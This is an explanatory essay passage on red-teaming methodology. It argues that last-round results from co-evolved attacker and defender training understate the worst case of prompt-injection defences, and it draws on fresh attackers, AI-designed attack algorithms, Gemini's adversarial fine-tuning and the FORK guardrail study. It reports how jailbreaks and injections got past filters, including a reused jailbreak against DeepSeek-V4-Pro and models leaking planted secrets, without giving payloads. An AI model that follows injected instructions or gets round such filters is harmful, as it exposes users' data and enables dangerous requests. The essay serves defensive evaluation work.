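The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they do show how poorly the original results predicted performance against new attackers. For example, the attack success rate originally reported for Meta-SecAlign was 2% on the fixed attacks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and calendars.

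Data Sentinel is the closest of the twelve defences to a co-evolved one. Its developers trained the detector with a minimax objective, which optimises it against an attacker that is itself optimised to defeat it, and they reported that it missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker failed at first, found a few partly successful attacks midway through training, and then improved rapidly. If the attacker's training had stopped early, Data Sentinel would have looked secure.

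PIGuard did better than the other filters, but at a high price. When it was added to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the system completed fell from 74% to 39%. The clearer exception is GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model that resisted the search method better than the other models did:

| System | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
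| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| GPT-5 Mini with MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The medians exclude cases where the search never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

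On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search method attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### The precedent in image recognition

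The same problem had already arisen with image classifiers. Their defences are meant to stop adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they examined, which came from leading machine-learning conferences.

Nearly all of the developers had already tested their defences with adaptive attacks. Many had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original tests and used only known techniques. Most of the defences added no robustness. So an attacker that adapts can still miss weaknesses if it adapts in a way that doesn't suit the defence.

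Tramèr and colleagues found a related problem in defences that included adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacks made during its own training. If the training attack often misses weaknesses, the trained model won't resist a stronger attack. A co-evolving run with a weak or collapsed attacker has the same problem. Nasr and colleagues add that, in image recognition, only training that optimises attacks as the model learns has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack it used. This is a good argument for co-evolution as a training method, but also a reason to test the result with a different kind of attack.

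### What adversarial fine-tuning did for Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in a production model. In Google DeepMind's tests, an attacker plants text in an email or calendar event to try to make Gemini send out private information, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know the information or the earlier conversation, so one attack has to work across many conversations. The success rate is the share of held-out conversations in which the attacker's best attack works.

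Google generated successful attacks on earlier versions, paired them with safe responses and used the pairs to fine-tune Gemini 2.5. It then replayed attacks that had been optimised against Gemini 2.0, in a set of 1,799 prompts. These succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. But when Shi and colleagues optimised new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, with the same three algorithms, much of the apparent gain disappeared:

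| Task and attack algorithm | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points on average. But an adversary would choose TAP, and the calendar task was almost as vulnerable to it as before. The fine-tuning data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues suspect that the extra capability made some attacks easier, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better.

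Fine-tuning helped more when combined with another defence. After the retrieved text, Google added a warning not to reveal private information. With this warning, TAP's success rate in the calendar task was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning may also stop users from sharing private information on purpose, and Shi and colleagues think it probably overfits to their simple test.

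Even the new attacks came from algorithms that had helped produce the training data. Shi and colleagues say protection against other kinds of attack is therefore "unquantifiable".

### One frozen model and many attackers

The lower-bound problem is easiest to see when several attackers face the same frozen defender. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, ran such a comparison on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. These are success rates for a single attempt, averaged over 13 benchmarks:

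| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 4% to 7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 5% |
| Three search methods | 11% to 21% |
| RL-Hammer, an earlier reinforcement-learning attacker | 48% |
| PISmith | 87% |
| PISmith, trained on more varied examples | 99% |

The model and its worst-case attack success rate are the same in every row. A developer who had trained an attacker by ordinary reinforcement learning would have reported a 5% success rate, although the worst case is at least about 99%.

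Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't work because almost all the early attacks failed, so the attacker learned to repeat the few that had succeeded and stopped finding new ones. PISmith adds a reward for variety when successes are scarce, and gives each rare success more weight in training. Its success rate was 9% without the variety reward and 57% without the extra weighting. The attacker was a small model with 4 billion parameters, and the version that reached 87% had trained on only 100 examples.

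Yin and colleagues also attacked GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on AgentDojo. PISmith first achieved 38% of its goals within ten attempts. After they added tasks from a second benchmark to PISmith's training, it achieved 75%. The first result would have been a poor basis for a claim about GPT-5-nano's robustness, even though it came from a fresh attacker trained against that model.

### Attack methods designed by AI agents

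*Claudini* (2026) automates an earlier step, the design of attack algorithms. A coding agent, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, started with more than 30 published algorithms, wrote new ones, tested them within a fixed computing budget and used the results to write better ones.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that developers can use as a filter. On 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the best published algorithm got past the filter 48% of the time. The best algorithms from two independent runs of the agent succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, algorithms that the agent had developed on unrelated models reached a 100% success rate, while the best published one reached 82% even after automated tuning.

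Tramèr and colleagues had argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need tuning to the particular defence. *Claudini* weakens that claim but doesn't refute it. Its agent had a clear numerical score to improve, mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and didn't have to find the weak part of an unfamiliar system. *Claudini* proposes attacks of this kind as the minimum that a new defence should withstand. That seems reasonable where the tester has the access to the model's internals that these algorithms require.

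Some defences withstand automated attackers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defence configurations against an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before it reached the user, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when the developer knows exactly what to block, which is rarely the case with harmful advice.

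### Why a fresh attacker gets closer to the worst case

These results suggest that the developer could freeze the release candidate and then train or recruit a new attacker against it, instead of relying on the last-round result. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) similarly defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified.

Freezing the defender turns a game into an ordinary optimisation problem. During co-evolution, an attack that worked in one round may fail in the next because the defender has changed. If the defender is frozen, the attacker can build on what it has learned, and training can't cycle between old and new defences. An attacker that no change could improve would be a best response, and its success rate would equal W(d).

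Real training stops short of that, so the result is still a lower bound. But it can only tighten the existing one. If b₁ to bₖ are fresh attackers, all within the limits the developer has set, then

u(aₙ, dₙ) ≤ max{u(aₙ, dₙ), u(b₁, dₙ), …, u(bₖ, dₙ)} ≤ W(dₙ).

In the three-attack game, the last-round result against the defender hardened against attack A is 5%. A new attacker that finds only B raises the bound to 30%, and one that finds C raises it to 60%, the true worst case.

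Tava's experiment showed that freezing the defender doesn't prevent attacker collapse. A fresh attacker therefore needs either an incentive to keep exploring, like PISmith's, or several separate starts.

### Designing the test

The fresh attacker should not start as a copy of the co-trained one, because it would begin with the strategies that the defender has learned to resist and might never move beyond them. A different base model, training data and attack algorithm each make the two attackers less likely to miss the same weaknesses. GPT-Red's results against GPT-5.6 don't show how the model holds up against a fresh attacker, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

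A fresh, independent attacker should still have access to the published literature, because a real adversary can read it. In one *Claudini* experiment, Opus 4.6 began with a single older algorithm and internet access instead of the full library, and its best error score was 2.12 instead of 0.12. The developer should also replay old attacks. When Shi and colleagues tested eight added defences with three algorithms each, attacks optimised against the defended system did at least as well as attacks transferred from the undefended model in 16 of 24 cases, but the transferred attacks did better in the other eight.

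A test attacker's access and budget need to match those of the adversaries the developer wants to guard against, and it helps to test more than one level of each. For example, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives one attacker up to ten rounds of queries to the defended system and limits another to reusing attacks developed on a different system. The difference between their results shows how much a defence depends on limiting the attacker's feedback.

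Training the attacker once isn't enough, because it can miss a weakness by chance. If each training run has a 30% chance of finding a particular weakness, one run misses it 70% of the time, and five independent runs all miss it 17% of the time. Nasr and colleagues report high variance between runs of their search method and expect repeated runs to help considerably.

When there are several attackers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends taking the best attack for each input rather than the best attacker overall. If two attackers each reach 30% of the goals, their combined rate can range from 30%, when they reach the same goals, to 60%, when they reach entirely different ones. The combined rate uses both attackers' attempts, so the stated budget has to include both.

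Choosing the strongest attacker can also exaggerate the risk. If ten attackers each have a true success rate of 5% and the developer tests each on 100 goals, the highest measured rate will average about 8.6%. Shi and colleagues report the highest rate that any attack reached on their test conversations, so their figures may be a little too high. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the attacker on one set of goals and reporting its success rate on another.

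The test should also include people. Those in the competition often had little feedback and still won every challenge. Nasr and colleagues recommend also telling human testers how the defences work. But the share of human submissions that succeed is hard to interpret, because the competition rewarded short attacks and people who had already succeeded kept sending shorter versions. On one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter in place and 9.3% without it, though the filter probably didn't help attackers. Counting the goals that anyone reached, and recording how long each took, avoids this problem.

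The developer should report a curve of attack success against effort instead of a single success rate. Attacks on two systems may have the same success rate after 800 queries, even though one system usually fails within 15 queries and the other only after 500. Almost anyone could break the first, while rate limits and account bans might protect the second.

### How strong does the attacker have to be?

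However strong the fresh attacker is, a critic could reject the test result by imagining a stronger one. Nasr and colleagues deliberately come close to this position. They give the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power it takes to break. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could beat it in a day.

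That standard makes sense for a claim of security, but a release decision usually concerns the risk from particular adversaries. A developer can answer the critic by stating success per unit of attacker cost. Suppose an adversary spends F on developing an attack and c on each use, and the attack works with probability p. Over N targets, the cost per success is

(F + Nc) / (Np).

Shi and colleagues found that developing a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. If the development cost F is $10, the success rate p is 0.7 and sending is free, each success costs about 1.4 cents when the adversary uses the same attack on 1,000 targets, but about $14 when every target needs a new attack. A defence that stops one attack from working on many targets can therefore matter more than one that makes the first attack ten times as expensive.

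The cost of an attack is a poor guide when one success would be catastrophic, since a determined group might spend almost any amount. That cost also falls as attackers get better tools, so a figure measured at release goes out of date.

### When the fresh attacker fails

A failed search may mean that the defender is robust or that the search was bad. Running the same attacker on a model known to be vulnerable can expose a bad search, but PISmith's results show that an attacker can pass this check and still miss attacks that work on a harder target. On InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark, ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 46% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 61% against GPT-4.1-nano. Against Meta-SecAlign it succeeded only 6% of the time, while PISmith reached 99%.

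A better check is to run the fresh attacker against a hardened model that someone else has already broken. If it can't find a known weakness there, its failure against the release candidate is little evidence that the candidate is secure. The developer can also look at the attacker's training record. If its attacks became nearly identical before any of them succeeded, it has probably stopped searching for new ones.

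A flat curve of success against effort doesn't prove that a defence is robust. In a study by Nasr and colleagues, the search method usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but human attackers succeeded in the scenarios where it failed. The curve had flattened because the method had reached its limit. Nasr and colleagues therefore say that the most an evaluation can do is try hard to break a defence and fail.

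### More access than a real adversary

If a laboratory gives its attacker the model's weights, unlimited queries and a description of every safeguard, the result may overstate the danger from real adversaries who have none of these. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examined whether defences for image classifiers that were broken with full access might still hold against weaker attackers. It measured nine defences against adversaries of varying strength who could not see inside the model.

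The objection is sometimes sound, so tests should also give attackers the access they would realistically have. *Claudini*'s algorithms don't directly threaten a model whose weights stay private, but attackers do have full access to an open-weight model. Limiting access is often weak protection, however. PISmith only sends queries and reads outputs. Against MELON, the search method succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, compared with 95% with that information.

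Giving the attacker full access can still be useful in a release test. If the attacker uses that access well but rarely succeeds, the result is also reassuring about weaker adversaries. If the attacker often succeeds, the developer needs to find out how much of the danger remains when access is reduced.

### Patching after the test

If the fresh attacker succeeds and the developer trains the model on its attacks, that attacker is no longer fresh. The model will probably resist those attacks now, but Gemini 2.5 shows that this may be weak evidence that it would resist new ones.

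*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares the final adaptive attack to a model's test data. Once a developer has learned from test data, it can't serve as an independent test again. After each patch, the developer must therefore freeze the defence again and have a fresh attacker design a new adaptive attack against it. The developer should also report how many candidates failed before one passed, because if enough patches are tried, one that fixes nothing may eventually pass a fallible test.

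A developer can stop repeating the process and release a model with known weaknesses if successful attacks are rare or expensive enough, and can fix some of those weaknesses outside the model. Automated attackers make repeated testing affordable. PISmith, for example, needs only a small model and a few hundred examples at most for its results on Meta-SecAlign. Human testing costs more, so it makes sense to save at least one group of testers for the version that the developer expects to release.

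### Do these failures predict failures in large products?

These results predict fairly well that a determined attacker can get past the model itself, but they are much less useful for predicting how often an attack on the whole product would succeed or how much harm it would do.

Production models were among those that failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 appeared in the human competition, and Model Armor is a commercial Google filter. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each leaked all three planted secrets with their default safety settings on. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds, and Claude took longer. Greater capability alone does not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that robustness did not improve as much as general ability.

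But these experiments mostly tested a model with at most one added defence. A large provider can combine several, watch for suspicious accounts and limit what a deceived model can do. Shi and colleagues point out that Gemini's public version has safeguards their tests left out. Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tried, even in combination, but they didn't face a provider that was watching and responding. They also left out defences that set the model's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail against these in most of the scenarios. Those defences work only for tasks that can be planned in advance.

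Success rates also differed between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini under the same search method, so one system's rate can't safely be applied to another.

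## Is a result averaged over rounds more reliable?

A co-evolving run leaves behind a series of saved attackers, saved defenders and results, so a developer could pool these instead of relying on the last round. Whether that helps depends on what the developer averages. In the three-attack game, four procedures that could all pass for averaging give very different results:

| What the developer averages | Attack success rate |
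|---|---|
| The results of all rounds, each measured just after the defender update | 5% |
| The results of all three attacks against one defender | 31.7%, though one attack succeeds 60% of the time |
| The defenders, by drawing one at random for each conversation | 31.7% for every attack |
| The defenders' weights | Unknown until someone tests the new model |

Averaging the results of all rounds does not correct the flaw here, because every round has it. If the developer measured just after each attacker update instead, the average would be 60%. In a run where the defender improves, by contrast, the average is too high. The newest attacks in MART's four rounds drew unsafe answers 23.0% of the time on average, more than twice the 10.21% of the last round, because the average includes the failures of defenders that the developer has since replaced. More rounds reduce the error due to chance,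 but the larger sample comes from several different models.

Running all the saved attackers against one defender at least measures the model the developer wants to release. But an adversary will choose the attack that works best against it, so the 60% matters more than the average.

Choosing a defender at random makes the worst case less severe, because the adversary can't tailor its attack without knowing which defender will respond.

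Averaging the weights produces a fourth model with none of these guarantees. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. It returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1, and also if both are −1. Averaging those two versions makes both weights 0, so the averaged network always returns zero. An averaged defender could be better or worse than the models that went into it, so the developer has to test it as a new release candidate.

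### Why random draws can come close to equilibrium

The argument for drawing defenders at random relies on a classic result about regret. A player's average regret is how much better it would have done per round if it had used the best single strategy in every round.

Suppose the two sides play T rounds, with an average success rate of ū. Write ā for a random draw from the T attackers and d̄ for a random draw from the T defenders. The attacker's average regret is

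R₁ = (maximum of u(a, d̄) over all attackers a) − ū,

because a fixed attacker's average result over the T rounds is the same as its expected result against a random draw from the T defenders. The defender wants a low success rate, so its average regret is

R₂ = ū − (minimum of u(ā, d) over all defenders d).

Adding the two gives

maximum of u(a, d̄) − minimum of u(ā, d) = R₁ + R₂.

The success rate at equilibrium lies between the two terms on the left, so if both sides have small regret, both terms are close to that rate, and neither side can gain more than R₁ + R₂ by switching from its random draw to another strategy. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* proves a version of this result for networks of many players, and *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) credits the two-player result to Freund and Schapire (1999).

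The average result over all rounds, ū, differs from the worst case for a random draw of defenders, which is ū + R₁ by the first equation. In the three-attack game, the average result after patching is 5%, but any one attack used in every round would have averaged 31.7%. The attacker's regret, R₁, is therefore 26.7 points, and the average understates the worst case by that amount. The defender's regret is −26.7 points, so the two regrets sum to zero and the random draws are exactly at equilibrium. With a cross-play matrix, a developer can calculate this correction for the saved attackers.

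However, regret falls slowly. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) shows that a standard method needs a number of rounds proportional to (log n)/ε² to get within ε of equilibrium in a game with n strategies per side. For multiplicative weights, a common bound on each side's average regret after T rounds is √(ln n / 2T). With three strategies and the four rounds that MART had, the bound is 37 percentage points, which guarantees almost nothing. Reducing it to one point takes about 5,500 rounds. The bound also assumes that each side learns how all its strategies would have done.

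### The guarantee belongs to the mixture

None of this helps a developer who releases only the last checkpoint, whose worst case in the three-attack game is still 60%.

Researchers who train language models on human preferences have the same problem, because they often treat the training as a game between two models. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves convergence for a mixture of the models from all rounds. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves a guarantee for a game with several players, but "at the cost of storing a sequence of past policies". In *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues object to the storage and computation needed to keep and run many past models.

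Wang and colleagues' alternative is to make a single model converge, using Sokota and colleagues' magnet. They solve the game with the magnet in place, move the magnet to the solution and repeat. They prove that these solutions approach the equilibrium of the original game, whereas *NashDreamer* described moving magnets as lacking a convergence proof. The difference may be that Wang and colleagues move the magnet only after solving the current game, which makes the process easier to analyse. Like the earlier theorems, their proof needs a convex-concave payoff.

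A developer could also train one model to imitate the mixture. Language models already generate text by random sampling, so one model could in principle give each answer about as often as the mixture does. But the imitation would be imperfect, and the resulting model would be another new release candidate.

### Retries against a mixture

The 31.7% applies to one attempt. If the developer draws a new defender for each attempt, five independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

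1 − (1 − 0.317)⁵ = 85%.

The figure is 34% against the all-round defender from the earlier example, which lets through 8% of every attack. Mixing specialists works much less well than using a defender without a serious weakness.

The adversary also must not be able to tell which defender was drawn. If the three defenders phrase their answers differently, an adversary can send a harmless message first, recognise the defender and choose the attack that succeeds 60% of the time. Permanently assigning each user one defender also helps the adversary. Someone who tries attacks A, B and C once each would then succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 73%, compared with 68% when the developer draws a new defender for each attempt. They could also keep using whichever attack worked.

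These calculations treat the attempts as independent, but adversaries learn from failure. Wallace and colleagues tested the same attacking model with and without access to the results of its earlier queries. Given the same number of queries, it broke the defender more often when it could see those results, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

### Keeping old opponents

A developer can also use the saved models during training, so that the defender still resists old attacks. The oldest method is fictitious play, in which each side trains against an even mixture of every strategy its opponent has used so far. In a two-player zero-sum game, each side's average strategy converges to equilibrium, though its current strategy may keep changing.

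Evolutionary computation also uses tests against past opponents. *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (Rosin and Belew, 1997) introduced the hall of fame, which permanently keeps the best individual of each generation and tests new ones against a sample of past winners. *Tracking the Red Queen* (Cliff and Miller, 1995) used old opponents for measurement, testing the current individual against its opponents' ancestors. In the three-attack game, this test reveals the cycle. From the latest round backwards, the attackers' success rates against the current defender are 5%, 30%, 60%, 5%, 30% and 60%. A defender that had kept its old defences would not show this pattern.

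A developer who wants to test whether a model has forgotten how to resist old attacks needs a permanent copy of them, because the training pool may not keep them. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one model as both attacker and defender and save the attacks that succeed. They replay an attack more often if the defender still does badly on it or has rarely seen it again, and remove it once the defender's score on it reaches a threshold. This saves training effort, but a later update could reopen the weakness, and the pool would no longer contain the attack that reveals it.

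Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combine these ideas in a method called policy-space response oracles. It repeats three steps:

1. Play every saved strategy against every saved opponent and record the results in a matrix.
2. Use the matrix to choose a mixture of strategies for each side.
3. Train a new strategy for each side against the other side's mixture, and add it to the pool.

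Different weightings of the opponents give different familiar methods. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives ordinary alternating training, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give the double oracle algorithm. Double oracle is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, but it may have to add every possible strategy first.

The three-attack game shows how. Suppose the pool starts with attack C and the defender hardened against A, and each side adds its best response to the other's mixture whenever that improves its result:

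| Attacks in the pool | Defenders in the pool, by the attack they block | Success rate at the pool's equilibrium | Best attack against that mixture of defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 60% | 60% (C) |
| C | A, C | 5% | 60% (B) |
| B, C | A, C | 40.6% | 40.6% (B or C) |
| B, C | A, B, C | 22.2% | 50.6% (A) |
| A, B, C | A, B, C | 31.7% | 31.7% (any) |

In the fourth row, the pool contains all three defenders and two of the three attacks. A developer who calculated the equilibrium from the matrix would report an attack success rate of 22.2%, but attack A, which is not yet in the pool, would succeed against the same mixture of defenders 50.6% of the time. The method finds A at the next step because it searches all the attacks for the best response, which is easy when there are only three. For language models, reinforcement learning has to search for the best response, and it may miss the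 attack.

Equilibrium weights have another drawback for training. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a strategy trained only against opponents drawn with these weights may do badly in situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches. They therefore give every saved opponent at least a small probability of being chosen.

### FORK

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models. Its defender is a guardrail that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes, such as a bank transfer. When the guardrail rejects an action, it writes a message that the agent needs to correct its plan, but an attacker can also read it. For example, if the agent tries to change a rent payment and an attacker has slipped in a new account number, a fixed refusal may make the agent give up on paying the rent, while a message that explains the rule may tell the attacker what evidence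 to forge.

The attacker and the guardrail each keep a library of written advice, which other models revise after every round, while both sides' model weights stay fixed. For training, Man and colleagues wrote 65 pairs of goals, each with a harmful goal and a harmless one in the same simulated environment. The attacker gets five attempts at each harmful goal and sees the guardrail's messages and a summary of its own earlier attempts. A program then checks the state of the environment to see which goals the agent carried out.

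After each update, Man and colleagues save the library and measure how often every saved attacker succeeds against every saved guardrail. They choose the attackers for the next round by the maximin rule, which finds the mixture with the highest success rate against whichever guardrail resists it best, and they choose the guardrails by the reverse rule. Both mixtures also give every checkpoint at least a small probability. They score each guardrail separately on harmless goals with no attacker present, because attack success alone would favour a guardrail that rejects everything.

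They ran four attacker updates and four guardrail updates, with these results on the training pairs:

| Guardrail | Average success rate of the saved attackers | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 51.0% | Third |
| After update 1 | 36.5% | Third |
| After update 2 | 32.7% | Third |
| After update 3 | between 32.7% and 37.5% | Second |
| After update 4 | between 32.7% and 37.5% | Fourth |

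All of the improvement came from the first two updates, so Man and colleagues chose the guardrail from update 2 instead of the last one. It had the lowest average and the lowest maximum (35.9%), and when under attack, the agent completed more harmless goals with it than with any other guardrail.

No attacker was strongest against every guardrail, whereas in GPT-Red's smaller experiments, later attackers did better against nearly all saved defenders. There may also have been some forgetting, meaning that the guardrail got worse at stopping an earlier attacker. The second attacker succeeded 31.2% of the time against the guardrail from update 2. It was the strongest attacker against the guardrail from update 3, where the fourth attacker reached 39.1%, so its success rate rose by at least 7.9 points. A rise of that size is about five goals out of 65 and could be chance.

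Testing against the pool of saved attackers changed the choice of guardrail more than it changed the measured success rates. When Man and colleagues had just made the guardrail from update 2, the latest attacker succeeded against it 31.2% of the time. The strongest saved attacker later had a success rate less than five percentage points higher. Against the final guardrail, the latest attacker was also the strongest, so the last-round result would have equalled the maximum over the pool.

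Man and colleagues say that these results come from the training pairs and don't estimate performance on new ones. To measure that, they tested the chosen guardrail on FORK-World, a separate set of scenarios with a different attacking model, and compared it with other versions:

| Version | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against a maximin mixture | 31.1% | 68.4% |
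| Trained against the latest opponent only | 36.2% | 67.5% |
| Trained against an attacker that never learned | 35.8% | 64.2% |
| Untrained, with a fixed refusal message | 30.3% | 58.6% |

Training against only the latest attacker reduced attack success no more than training against one that never learned. This is the best evidence from language models that keeping old opponents matters, but it isn't strong. The maximin mixture's five-point advantage is less than two standard errors, assuming the two results are independent, and each version was trained only once. The untrained guardrail with a fixed refusal also let through slightly fewer attacks than the fully trained one. Training mainly helped the agent finish its legitimate work.

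The choice of guardrail, the model that reads the library, made a bigger difference than the choice of opponents. These tests used Qwen3-32B as the guardrail. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while keeping the same library and agent, lowered the attack success rate from 31.1% to 22.1%.

### What the saved attackers can't find

A cross-play matrix reveals forgetting and cycling only among attacks that some saved attacker uses. Attackers saved from one run usually share a base model, a reward and a set of starting prompts, so if the last one never learned to beat the defender, adding twenty earlier checkpoints is unlikely to help. Man and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker trained offline against their frozen guardrail might find other failures.

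The pool becomes more useful if the developer adds attackers from separate runs, or attackers that were trained fresh against earlier releases. The older attackers are no longer fresh, but they may still reveal a weakness that a later update reopened.

### Mean, maximum or equilibrium weights

Suppose a developer has frozen the release candidate and tested every saved attacker against it. The simplest summary is the mean, but it depends on which attackers are in the pool. In the mostly transitive example, the last-round result is 20%, but the mean of all three attackers' results against the last defender is 15%, because it includes two attackers that the third has surpassed. Averaging would therefore make the defender look safer than the last round does.

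Attacker collapse causes the same problem, because many of the saved attackers may be near-copies. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, a method for comparing AI systems that is meant to correct for near-copies. It treats the matrix as a game, finds the equilibrium and scores each player against the equilibrium mixture of opponents. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that when systems face tasks instead of each other, the method reduces to solving one zero-sum game on the table of scores. A cross-play matrix of attackers and defenders has the same form as that table.

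Suppose ten attackers are in the pool for the three-attack game. Eight use A, one uses B and one uses C:

| Defender hardened against | Mean | Equilibrium-weighted | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13% | 31.7% | 60% |
| B | 51.5% | 31.7% | 60% |
| C | 30.5% | 31.7% | 60% |

The mean strongly favours the defender hardened against A only because the pool contains eight copies of that attack. Under Nash averaging, the copies share the one-third weight that A would have had alone, and the three defenders tie.

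The choice of weights can change the conclusion. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published scores of 20 players on 54 Atari games, the human player tied with the best programs. They concluded that the usual claim of better-than-human performance came from a set of games that favoured the programs.

Nash averaging is only as good as its data, according to Balduzzi and colleagues, so it can't give weight to an attack that is missing from the pool. A slight change in the data can also move the equilibrium abruptly, and in one of their examples this lowers a player's score from even odds of winning to about 18%. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the protection against copies holds in two-player zero-sum games but can fail in others. The guarantees for policy-space response oracles have the same limit, according to *A Generalized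 Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019). FORK stays within that limit by building the matrix from attack success alone and measuring usefulness separately.

For a release decision, the main problem is that equilibrium weights answer the wrong question. They describe attackers who face a mixture of defenders, but the developer is about to release one, and an adversary can concentrate on its particular weakness. If a₁ to aₙ are the saved attackers, all within the limits the developer has set, and d is the release candidate, then

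any weighted average of u(aᵢ, d) ≤ maximum of u(aᵢ, d) ≤ W(d).

The maximum is the tightest of these lower bounds, and it is at least as high as the last-round result if the pool includes the last attacker. The mean varies less by chance, so it is more useful for tracking a training run. Equilibrium weights are more useful for choosing which opponents to train against next.

The highest measured rate tends to be too high, as it does with several fresh attackers, so the developer should rerun the strongest saved attacker on new goals.

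## Is a fixed external test suite more reliable?

The saved attackers in a pool come from one developer's training run, so nobody can compare their success rates with another company's. A fixed external suite is a set of tests that people outside the company write once and run unchanged on every model. It is more reliable than the last-round result for comparing models and catching old faults, but it is usually worse at finding new ones. A strong model can score almost perfectly on a fixed suite and still lose to an adaptive attacker most of the time.

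### The same test every time

The last-round result can fall just because the attacker got weaker, but the attacks in a fixed suite stay the same.

An outside tester can also choose the tests before seeing any results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. In DeepSeek's own report, V4 competed with leading American models, but it did worse on some of CAISI's benchmarks that the report had left out. Those benchmarks measured ability, not safety, but a developer can be just as selective about which red-teaming results it publishes.

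Software developers rerun tests for old failures on every new version of a program, a practice called regression testing. A test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows why this is worth doing for models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) first asked the model directly for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused every time. They then tried a jailbreak shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort.

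A suite that included this prompt would have revealed the fault before release. A co-evolved attacker might have missed it, because nothing in its training makes it try attacks that worked on an earlier product. Finding the fault before release matters more for V4-Pro than for most models because its weights are public, so DeepSeek can't patch the copies people have already downloaded.

A regression suite is most useful if the developer looks at individual attacks as well as the total. Suppose 50 of 500 attacks succeed against the old model and 40 against the new one. The attack success rate has fallen from 10% to 8%, but the new model may have blocked 30 of the 50 attacks that used to succeed and let through 20 that the old model blocked. A developer who looked only at the total would miss those 20.

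### How the suites are made and scored

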